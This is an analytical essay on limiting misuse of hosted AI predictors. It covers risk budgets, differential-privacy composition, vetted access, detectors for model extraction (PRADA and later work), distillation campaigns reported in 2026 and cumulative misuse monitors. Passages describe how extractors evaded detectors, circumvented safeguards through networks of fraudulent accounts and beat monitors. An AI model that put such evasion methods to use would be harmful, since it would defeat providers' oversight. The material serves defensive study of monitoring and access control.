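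The officer's position is closer to MixMatch's. A shipping insurer would also ask about ports, carriers and customs, so a measure of unusualness would probably charge the officer the ordinary rate. Scientists could be charged more, because the measure charges most where the models disagree, and much research is about cases that existing knowledge doesn't settle, such as compounds that nobody has tested.

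A provider could drop the calibration and attach a one-minute puzzle to every answer. One processor would then need about an hour for the shortlist and more than eight days for the sensitivity analysis. Users can also rent machines to solve many puzzles at once. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that people with faster hardware finish sooner. Calibration could work against planning only if the provider had a measure that rises specifically with planning, and no one has published one.

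### Counting risk instead of queries

The Scientist AI design suggests a budget that limits added risk rather than the number of questions a user asks. Besides the guardrail's threshold α for each answer, Bengio and colleagues set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole deployment. It limits how much all the released answers together may raise the log-odds of the specified harm H, compared with a system that never answers.

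Answers that each pass the guardrail can still add up to more than A_safe, so Bengio and colleagues treat the overall limit as a separate condition that designers must check or assume. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, using either one fixed threshold for each answer or an online risk budget. With the online budget, the system would subtract each answer's estimated risk from a running allowance and stop releasing risky answers when the allowance ran out.

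Suppose H has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if the system stays silent, and the designers are willing to let that chance double. A_safe is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If it is divided equally among the 1,620 answers in the officer's operation, each answer can add about 0.00043. The guardrail would have to detect a rise in the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1.0004 in 10,000. Forecasts of rare events are far less precise than that, so with equal shares the system's decisions would mostly reflect its own estimation errors.

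An online budget doesn't give every question an equal share, and it suits science much better because answers that add no risk use none of the budget. The hydrologist could run the whole sweep, and the officer could plan deliveries all month. The budget would restrict only searches whose answers make H more likely, which is a better target than planning in general. Its accuracy depends on the same Predictor that answers the questions. If the Predictor underestimates the harm in one answer for a reason that also applies to the next thousand, the budget will undercount the harm in all of them.

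It is also hard to add the risks correctly. Let Lᵢ be the log-odds of H if the system releases the first i answers and withholds the rest. Then

L_N − L₀ = Σ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all N answers, so these increases do add up to the total. The guardrail measures something slightly different. It compares releasing one answer with withholding it, while leaving the rule for every other query unchanged. Suppose two answers reveal the same important fact. Withholding either one makes no difference if the system is going to release the other, so each has a measured increase of zero, yet releasing both is riskier than releasing neither.

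Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem. They write that a concrete deployment must establish how the individual changes in log-odds relate to the total, but they don't provide that relation. One option they leave for later, resetting the budget for each episode, would miss any harm that builds up over several episodes.

### How losses add up in differential privacy

Statisticians already run budgets for answers that are acceptable one at a time but harmful together. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, protects individuals in a database by adding random noise to each published result. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

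P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A small ε means that the results would look almost the same whether or not any particular person was in the database.

Suppose the relief agency wants to know how many people in the district need insulin. Adding noise with a typical error of about ten people gives ε = 0.1. Someone who could ask the question 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and get within one or two people of the true number. The definition accounts for this through composition. If answers have losses ε₁ to ε_k, the loss from all of them together is at most

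ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

For the 100 answers the total is 10, and the factor e^ε rises from about 1.1 to about 22,000. A data owner therefore chooses a total in advance, subtracts each answer's ε and stops answering when nothing remains. Under a more refined theorem, the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but there is a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. If that probability is one in a million, the total for 1,620 answers at ε = 0.01 each falls from 16.2 to about 2.3.

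Giving each analyst a separate budget fails if they share what they learn. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which describes a privacy system for measuring online advertising, includes a proof that the budgets of colluding parties add up, with an additional factor of two in some cases. If twelve analysts each have a budget of 1, the guarantee for each is that one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e¹, about 2.7. For the twelve together, the limit is e¹², about 163,000. A provider that gives each account its own allowance of forecasts has the same problem.

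*DProvDB* (2023) calls for data owners to limit both the total privacy loss from all analysts and the loss from each one. The total limit holds even if all the analysts collude, but heavy use by one can leave less for the rest. The paper also warns that drawing fresh budget for every query can use up the allowance quickly.

The other response is to coordinate the noise. The data owner can give the most trusted analyst a slightly noisy answer, and give a less trusted analyst that same answer with more noise added. If the two pool their answers, they learn nothing beyond what the trusted analyst already knew. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) requires that the privacy loss from any group's pooled answers not exceed the largest budget in the group. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) addresses a related difficulty. An analyst's budget should depend on how far the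 owner trusts them, and that trust can change after the first release.

Coordinated noise would do little to limit planning. It works when analysts ask about the same thing, but a planning search is useful because it covers different plans. If one analyst asks about thirty plans and another asks about thirty others, they can combine the answers into a shortlist of sixty. A more basic difference is that ε comes from a theorem that holds whatever analysts do with the answers, while Bengio and colleagues' risk budget has to rely on a forecast of what people will do with them.

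### Vetting the user instead of counting

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic control access to their most hazardous capabilities by user and purpose, and put little emphasis on how many answers each user gets.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. The two models differ in what they will answer and who can use them. Rosalind refused 9.4% of a set of questions about hazardous biology, compared with 29.2% for Astra. OpenAI gives access to Rosalind only to organisations that show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use, good governance and control over who logs in.

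The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that when OpenAI launched the first Rosalind model in April, use during the preview didn't count towards customers' existing credits or tokens. Access depended on approval rather than on how much customers used the model. OpenAI has since started charging for it, but offers eligible academic laboratories sponsored access, according to *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

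One of Rosalind's conditions requires customers to have a qualified person review the model's results before those results inform experiments, publications or important decisions. In the officer's loop, a person would have to do this review after the eight probabilities are compared and before the truck is sent. This slows an automated loop without limiting the number of queries, but OpenAI has to rely largely on customers to follow the rule.

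Anthropic has a similar scheme for computer security, the *Cyber Verification Program*. It offers three levels of access, for defensive work, for authorised attacks on a client's or employer's own systems, and for tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. The two higher levels are open only to organisations and are limited to 75 and 25 approved users respectively. Anthropic requires data retention for almost all participants so that it can monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. The published conditions do not limit the number of queries.

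The programme also restricts how approved firms share access. An approved firm needs separate approval to offer its customers a finished service or a product that keeps them from directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. A provider of a hosted predictor could use the same rule to stop an approved laboratory from reselling raw probabilities to an unapproved operator.

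Vetting allows heavy scientific use. Researchers can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project under Anthropic's *expanding support for scientists*, which would buy 125,000 answers at 40 cents each, enough for ten of the sensitivity analyses above. But vetting takes time. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the defensive level in two days and for the middle level in two weeks, and says middle-level decisions are currently taking longer. An agency with twelve days to deliver water filters after a flood would therefore need to apply in advance.

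RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra, describes managed access as part of one of four layers of defence against a biological attack. The other layers are control of materials such as synthetic DNA, early detection, and rapid response. Guerra assumes that people will find ways around any single measure.

Applicants in biology and computer security are unusually easy to vet because those fields have registered companies, professional certificates and recognised institutions. Planning has nothing comparable. Relief agencies, insurers, traders and students all have good reasons to compare possible actions, so a provider would have to judge each application on its stated purpose. It could instead vet only hazardous topics and accounts that want more than, say, 20,000 answers a month. The officer would then need no approval, and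 neither would anyone else with a good proposer and a harmless-sounding goal.

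## What has the detection of model extraction shown?

A provider that doesn't vet its customers has to recognise the unwanted ones from what they send. Providers have the most experience of this with model extraction, and have had the most success against very large operations. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported tracing extraction campaigns that used many coordinated accounts. Academic detectors, which mostly examine one client at a time, did well in their first tests but missed later kinds of extraction.

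### The first detectors

Paying customers could copy models hosted by BigML and Amazon, as Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). These services returned a confidence score with each answer, and for simple models the scores can be enough to recover the model itself. A logistic regression, for example, turns d measurements x₁ to x_d into a probability p using d weights and a constant b:

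ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Each query gives one equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns for d measurements, so an extractor needs only eleven suitable queries to work out a model with ten measurements. Neural networks have far too many weights for this, so extractors usually train a copy on the answers instead.

The paper describes limiting the information in each answer as the most obvious countermeasure. A service can return a category without a score, which makes extraction less effective but doesn't prevent it. A hosted predictor can do little to limit its answers this way, because its product is a probability.

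In 2018, Manish Kesarwani and colleagues instead proposed a monitor that follows the queries and answers of each customer, or of several customers working together, and estimates how much of the model they could have reconstructed so far. It warns the owner when the estimate gets too high. One difficulty is that honest customers can learn a lot about a model too. The hydrologist's 10,000 questions about a levee would cover much of the model's behaviour on that topic.

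### How PRADA tests a client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked at how a client's queries relate to each other, without judging whether any single query is suspicious. They studied image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Extractors at the time generated many artificial images at controlled distances from earlier ones, and the researchers expected this to leave a pattern that ordinary use would not.

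For each new image, PRADA does the following:

1. The classifier assigns the image to a category, say the digit 7.
2. PRADA measures how far the image is from the stored images that the same client sent earlier and that the classifier also called a 7. It records the smallest of these distances. For images, it uses Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
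3. It stores the new image for later comparisons only if that smallest distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average of the smallest distances among the stored images, minus one standard deviation, and it never goes down.
4. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances for the client, it sets aside any that are more than three standard deviations from the average. It then tests how closely the rest follow a bell curve.
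5. If the fit is worse than a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

The test in step 4 is the Shapiro-Wilk test, which computes

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)².

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the average distance, and the aᵢ are constants that depend on where n draws from a bell curve are expected to fall. W lies between 0 and 1, and values near 1 mean the distances fit a bell curve well. An extractor whose artificial images are all about equally far from earlier ones produces a spike in the distribution of distances, which lowers W.

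Juuti and colleagues expect ordinary clients' distances to follow a bell curve because the distance between two random points in a bounded space is approximately normal. But PRADA records the distance to the nearest stored image, which is a different quantity. The method therefore relies mainly on their experiments, in which ordinary clients' distances looked bell-shaped.

They tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of German traffic signs. They used two of their own extraction methods, T-RND and COLOR, and two earlier ones, one by Tramèr and colleagues and one by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. The last four columns of the table give the number of queries each method had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

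| Classifier and threshold δ | False positives | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | Not tested |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one kind of client | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

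PRADA detected both earlier extraction methods, Papernot's and Tramèr's, on both classifiers with no false positives. It caught Papernot's method after 120 of its 1,600 queries on digits and after 430 of 6,680 on traffic signs. It detected Tramèr's method only after about half of its 10,000 queries, but Juuti and colleagues aren't worried by this delay because that method copies neural networks slowly. Their own method, T-RND, was harder to detect, and on traffic signs PRADA missed it unless they raised the detection threshold δ to 0.94.

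Juuti and colleagues measured PRADA's false-positive rates by simulating ordinary clients, most of whom sent 6,000 randomly chosen images. They divided each client's queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted a block as a false positive if it contained at least one alarm. If the blocks were independent, a rate of 0.1% per block would give a client who sends 6,000 queries an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, and a rate of 0.6% would give a 51% chance. The real chances may be lower, because PRADA reuses old distances in every test and its alarms probably cluster in a few clients.

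PRADA can raise false alarms on honest customers. Juuti and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that sends pictures of a road sign as it approaches, using 207 series of 30 pictures each. Pictures are very similar within a series but not across series, so the distances between them don't follow a bell curve. At the threshold that catches T-RND, this traffic triggers many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues conclude that the threshold has to suit each use and that a provider perhaps can't rely on PRADA in every setting. A scientist's parameter sweep might cause similar trouble, because its queries differ from each other by regular steps.

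PRADA also needs more than 100 distances before it runs its first test, so the officer would finish the shortlist of 59 queries before then. Storage is a smaller problem. The data for a client who sends 6,000 traffic-sign queries takes up about 30 megabytes, so a million such clients would need about 30 terabytes.

### What came after PRADA

*D-ADD* (2025) confirms that PRADA works well against the type of extraction Papernot introduced, but finds it insensitive to three later types, KnockoffNets, DFME and DFMS. PRADA assumes that a malicious client's queries come from clearly different sources. In *D-ADD*'s simulation of KnockoffNets, the distances didn't show the departure from a bell curve that PRADA relies on.

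Other defences alter the answers. *QUEEN* (2024) marks out a sensitive region of queries and limits how many of them the provider answers honestly. It can then return altered probabilities meant to misdirect the training of a copy. *QUEEN* also gives a theoretical limit on how well anyone could reconstruct the original answers from the altered ones. An honest customer with many questions in the sensitive region can receive altered answers too. With a hosted predictor this could do serious harm, because an agency that received an altered probability might send its filters through the wrong port.

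A provider could try milder changes that leave the top-ranked category correct, so customers who want only the category notice nothing. According to *D-ADD*, these changes offer almost no protection against extractors who need only the category. Juuti and colleagues had already found that full probabilities made almost no difference to how often a copy agreed with the original.

Random errors in the answers don't help much either, at least in theory. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) considers a model that sorts inputs into two categories with a flat boundary in d dimensions. Without any defence, an extractor can copy it to within an error ε using a number of queries proportional to

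d × ln(1/ε).

Reducing the error tenfold adds only a fixed number of queries per dimension. The paper treats any defence as a procedure that sometimes replaces the true answer with a false one. For the kind of extraction it studies, such a defence increases the number of queries only by a logarithmic factor. Honest customers would also receive false answers, and most would have no reason to ask enough questions to notice.

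Users who know how a detector works and adapt their queries to it have evaded PRADA and similar detectors, but they usually had to send several times as many queries. Ari Karchmer proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence that only observes queries can both admit ordinary clients and reliably prevent extraction of models that a modest-sized decision tree can represent.

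Karchmer's theorem rules out a guarantee for those models, but it doesn't settle whether real extractors will be careful enough to go unnoticed. The extractors that providers reported in 2026 weren't careful enough, and much of the evidence against them came from information that PRADA doesn't use, such as payment details and the timing of requests across accounts.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

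By 2026, extractors had moved on from image classifiers to large language models. Companies often distil their own large models by training a small, cheap model on the large one's answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation. Both use the same technique, so a log of answers alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

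In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies bought access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

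| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
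| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The content of the requests gave Anthropic several clues. Customers normally use a language model for a wide range of things, but these accounts sent enormous numbers of highly repetitive requests about a few abilities that are valuable for training. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Any business might send such a request once, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

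Other clues linked the accounts to each other. In DeepSeek's case, many accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. To identify the company behind each campaign, Anthropic compared network addresses, technical information attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It reports high confidence in all three attributions.

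Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a sudden change across many accounts is evidence that one organisation controls them.

The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, less than half of the officer's 1,620 queries. Moonshot's accounts were much busier, averaging at least 3,400 each, since 3.4 million exchanges went through hundreds of accounts. A provider that judged each account on volume alone would have missed many of the other accounts or flagged a large number of ordinary customers. The accounts stood out because they resembled each other.

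Price doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the 16.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would total 164 to 410 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, they would cost $8 million to $20 million, which a company developing a leading model could afford. Interconnects also suggests that the value of copying Claude changes quickly, because its skill at agent tasks was unusual at the time but other models would probably offer similar skill within months.

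Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic competes with the three companies, and it uses the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The post describes the evidence but doesn't include the logs, so readers can't check how many innocent accounts had similar patterns. Anthropic responded to the campaigns by building new classifiers and checking educational, security-research and start-up accounts more strictly, because extractors had often used such accounts. Honest students, researchers and small companies therefore faced the stricter checks too.

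### Safeguards that customers couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards changed the model's answers to suspected distillers without telling them. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers objected because a silent drop in quality could distort their evaluations of the model, and that Anthropic apologised. Anthropic then began visibly sending suspected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

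Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. It said that users can probe visible safeguards, so providers need time to make them robust. With hidden safeguards, Anthropic could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that this "was the wrong tradeoff". WinBuzzer noted that the visible version might be easier to probe and might flag more innocent users while the classifiers improved.

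I think the objection to hidden safeguards would be even stronger for a hosted predictor. A researcher may notice when a language model writes a poor essay, but if a predictor returned 0.4 when its real estimate was 0.7, the officer would probably find out only after the filters were late.

### What Anthropic measured in October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence points to a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. The measurement covers only the reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which are now 10 to 100 times fewer than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. These tokens record the model's working before it gives its final answer. Distillers value them most because they show a smaller model how to reach an answer.

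Anthropic changed several things at once:

- It restricted where reasoning records can go. For example, older Claude models with weaker protection can no longer read the records of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting record.
- It added a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic describes it as roughly as robust as the safeguards against help with biological weapons.
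- It restricted persistent abusers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. A ban after two hours can disrupt a campaign that needs millions of answers, but it would come too late to stop an operation the size of the officer's, which could finish its 1,620 queries in about 16 minutes at the Start tier's rate.

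KultureGeek points out that the results are Anthropic's own and that nobody has audited them independently. Anthropic counted only extraction on its own platform, so the fall doesn't show whether distillers gave up or went to another provider. Anthropic also acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. Any provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so a distiller who went unnoticed both before and after the change would appear in neither figure.

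Anthropic introduced these measures together, so the overall reduction can't show how much each contributed. That matters for a hosted predictor, which might return only a probability and so have no reasoning record to protect. The bans and the search for linked accounts would still apply, but the other measures might not.

The classifier's reported false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The effect on customers depends on whether that rate applies to requests or accounts. If it applies to requests, a company that sends a million a day could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked each day. If it applies to accounts, fewer than one honest customer in a thousand would be affected, but each of those might lose much more than a single answer.

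Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, if it considers the filter's error rate to be below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts expensive for a distiller. KultureGeek notes that an honest customer flagged by mistake also pays, without receiving an answer. Some customers also had to adapt their software to the new handling of reasoning records.

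Anthropic bears some of the cost as well, having turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune. Anthropic argues that allowing extraction would be worse, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Its example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop it. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times.

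### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI's experience was similar. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign, begun in the first week of July, to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database, so the evidence was in the traffic that OpenAI's own service handled.

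In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an internal test in which automated attackers, adapting to the model's responses, tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

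At a 54.0% success rate, an attacker needs about two attempts for each success, and at 0.2% about 500. Each failure costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the account, so a low success rate also makes bans more effective. The average may still understate the risk, because an attacker who finds the rare approach that works can keep using it until OpenAI stops it. The comparison also changes the model and the safeguards together, and OpenAI ran the test itself with six attacker models, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

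OpenAI's test measures how well its models resist extraction, while Anthropic's figure is an estimate of how much extraction still happens on its service. Neither shows what share of distillers the company detects. Both measurements would miss a distiller who collects only final answers.

How much that gap matters depends on how useful final answers are for training. OpenAI studied this by training two copies of the same student model on a more capable model's coding and defensive security work. One copy received the exact reasoning, and the other received what users normally see, including final answers and summaries of the reasoning. After initial training, the copy with the exact reasoning generally did better on security tests. After further training, it was ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested and behind with less, according to OKdiario. OpenAI takes the results as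 support for protecting reasoning, but the results also suggest that a distiller can learn a good deal from the answers a provider has to show its customers.

OpenAI says its weekly enforcement actions against model extraction have ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of accounts, and that the activity increased significantly over the summer. It attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. Like Anthropic, it shares signs of these campaigns with other AI companies. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the accounts turned out to belong to honest customers. A provider would most need this number before using similar methods on a wider range of behaviour.

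Google has reported similar activity but hasn't named those responsible, according to CNAS (2026), a policy institute in Washington. CNAS describes distillation as a way around the security that protects companies' model weights, since an extractor needs only the model's answers. It also warns that once one developer has copied a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model. The queries in that second round would not appear in the original provider's logs.

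## Would a planning search stand out in the query log?

A provider that keeps its logs could probably find many planning loops. A loop sends batches of nearly identical questions about one outcome, and each batch builds on the best answers to the one before. Some ordinary research leaves the same pattern, though, and the provider can't tell from the pattern whether the operator's goal is harmful. A planning search is also more than a thousand times smaller than the extraction campaigns that providers have reported.

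### A planner's log beside a scientist's

Suppose the officer runs a search as large as the biggest one in LaLa-World, with three rounds of 30 plans. On the same morning, a hydrologist runs a parameter sweep to find when a levee is likely to fail. The table shows six made-up entries from each account, shortened to the part that changes. Within each account, every query begins with the same description and ends with the same question. The officer describes the flood and asks how likely the filters are to arrive by day twelve, while the hydrologist describes the levee and asks how likely it is to fail within a day.

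| Time | Officer's plan | Answer | Hydrologist's conditions | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Warehouse 3, carrier 1, port 4 | 0.61 | Rain 50 mm, river 3 m | 0.01 |
| 09:00 | Warehouse 5, carrier 6, port 2 | 0.79 | Rain 50 mm, river 4 m | 0.02 |
| 09:00 | Warehouse 8, carrier 1, port 7 | 0.44 | Rain 50 mm, river 5 m | 0.09 |
| 09:02 | Warehouse 5, carrier 2, port 2 | 0.84 | Rain 100 mm, river 3 m | 0.02 |
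| 09:02 | Warehouse 5, carrier 4, port 2 | 0.73 | Rain 100 mm, river 4 m | 0.06 |
| 09:04 | Warehouse 5, carrier 2, port 2, customs at night | 0.88 | Rain 100 mm, river 5 m | 0.21 |

Both accounts repeatedly send the same long background, keep one outcome fixed, change a few words each time and send queries faster than anyone could type.

They differ most clearly in how later queries relate to earlier answers. The hydrologist's program had its whole list before it sent anything. The officer's second round keeps warehouse 5 and port 2 because that combination scored best in the first. The provider holds both the questions and the answers, so it can test for this. Take the simplest loop, which picks one step at a time from eight options and carries the winner into the next batch. Over six decisions it does this five times. If an account's later queries had nothing to do with the answers, they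 would match the top score by luck one time in eight, and all five times with probability

(1/8)⁵ = 1/32,768.

A few dozen queries can therefore be strong evidence that a program is searching. But the test can't be applied to a shortlist of 59 plans sent in a single batch, because there is no later round to test. It would also flag harmless searches, such as the biochemist's search for the best mixture.

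The provider could also check whether the queries vary something the user can choose. The officer varies things the agency can choose, while the hydrologist varies rainfall, which nobody chooses. A language model could sort most queries this way, but whether something is a choice depends on who is asking. For example, the hydrologist's full sweep also varies how much water a dam releases, which the dam's manager chooses, and an insurer who asks about warehouses chooses none of them.

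The background text gives another clue. The log doesn't record a truck leaving, but the next day's description of the situation mentions that the filters left warehouse 5 half a day late. Over twelve days, these descriptions would build up an account of the agency carrying out the top-scoring options, whereas in a rollout "day four" comes up seconds after "day one". This day-by-day account is the best evidence in the log that someone is acting on the answers, but it reaches the provider only after the action, and only if the operator describes it truthfully.

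The next table adds the biochemist and the extraction campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

| Feature | Officer's search | Extraction campaigns | Hydrologist's sweep | Biochemist's optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 90 per decision, 540 for the operation (1,620 with three wordings of each question) | 150,000 to over 13 million per company | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Breadth | One situation | Many tasks within a few abilities | One levee | One reaction |
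| Repetition | High | High | High | High |
| Later queries depend on earlier answers | Yes, between rounds | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| One fixed outcome | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs the customer can choose | Yes | Not relevant | Mostly not | Yes |

Query volume distinguishes planning from extraction but doesn't help a provider find planners. The smallest extraction campaign was more than 1,600 times the size of the officer's 90-query search, and an average AlphaGenome user would set off a 90-query alarm every day. The officer's queries differ from those of both the extractors and the hydrologist in having fixed outcomes and depending on earlier answers. No feature in the table distinguishes the officer from the biochemist, because the biochemist is also planning.

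### Detecting harm that no single query reveals

Nobody seems to have published a detector for planning loops. The closest research is about harmful projects whose individual queries look innocent. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that harmless answers can add up to a harmful result. Later studies find that filters which judge one query at a time often miss such projects.

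Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure the harm in a whole set of answers. Let p₀ be the probability that a user gives to the right answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leak is

p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀).

A user who goes from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98, and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02, although both probabilities rose ninefold. To guarantee safety, a provider would have to limit the expected leak over all the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues suggest doing this by sometimes returning an empty reply, with a probability that depends on how much the worst case could leak. They also prove that limits of this kind always make the model less useful, because honest users need much of the same information. With a hosted predictor, both the insurer and the officer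 would lose some answers.

Other researchers have built detectors that keep a memory of each user. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected biology and security questions that safety-trained models refuse, and similar ones that the models answer. They split both kinds into smaller queries and tested whether a detector could tell which kind a query came from. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Llama Guard 3, a standard filter, scored 0.60 on single queries, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same kind.

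The researchers then saved the 30 most suspicious queries from each user's history of up to 400 and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the saved queries helped most when a capable model judged them. The method requires reliably linking each query to one user. It also gave many more false alarms when harmless queries made up most of a harmful user's history, as they would in many real accounts.

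Sequential monitors work within one conversation and give a new verdict as messages arrive. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed monitors of this kind in 2025 to catch harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested Chen's instructions alongside their own on 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations with an AI agent. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read everything so far caught 95.6% of the harmful ones, while one that read only the latest message caught 78.4%. Monitors using two versions of Chen's instructions caught about 94% and 95%.

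Pramod and colleagues also measured how often a monitor's first flag came after the agent had begun something harmful but before it had finished. The best monitor on this measure did so in 49.5% of harmful conversations, while the monitor that caught 95.6% of them did so in 16.6%. Nearly all the mistimed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm. Monitoring a planner would have the same difficulty. Eight questions about warehouses wouldn't justify stopping anyone, and by the time a truck on the road appears in the log, the first action has already happened. The real timing figures may be somewhat worse, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same harmless conversations they used for scoring, and a single model wrote all the conversations.

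Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what a user has obtained and ignore the reasons the user gives. Experts first list the components that a harmful project needs. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which components they supplied, as a row of yes-or-no entries v. The system merges the rows from all of a user's sessions:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ.

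Magnet flags the user once V covers a chosen share of the list for any project. Harmless sessions don't remove anything from V, so evidence from a month ago counts as much as evidence from today. On 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of the harmful users, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Isak and Dressman report precision, the share of flags that are right, instead of false-positive rates. Their scores fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. If that was the split, separate judging wrongly flagged three harmless scenarios (1.8%) and Magnet wrongly flagged six (3.6%).

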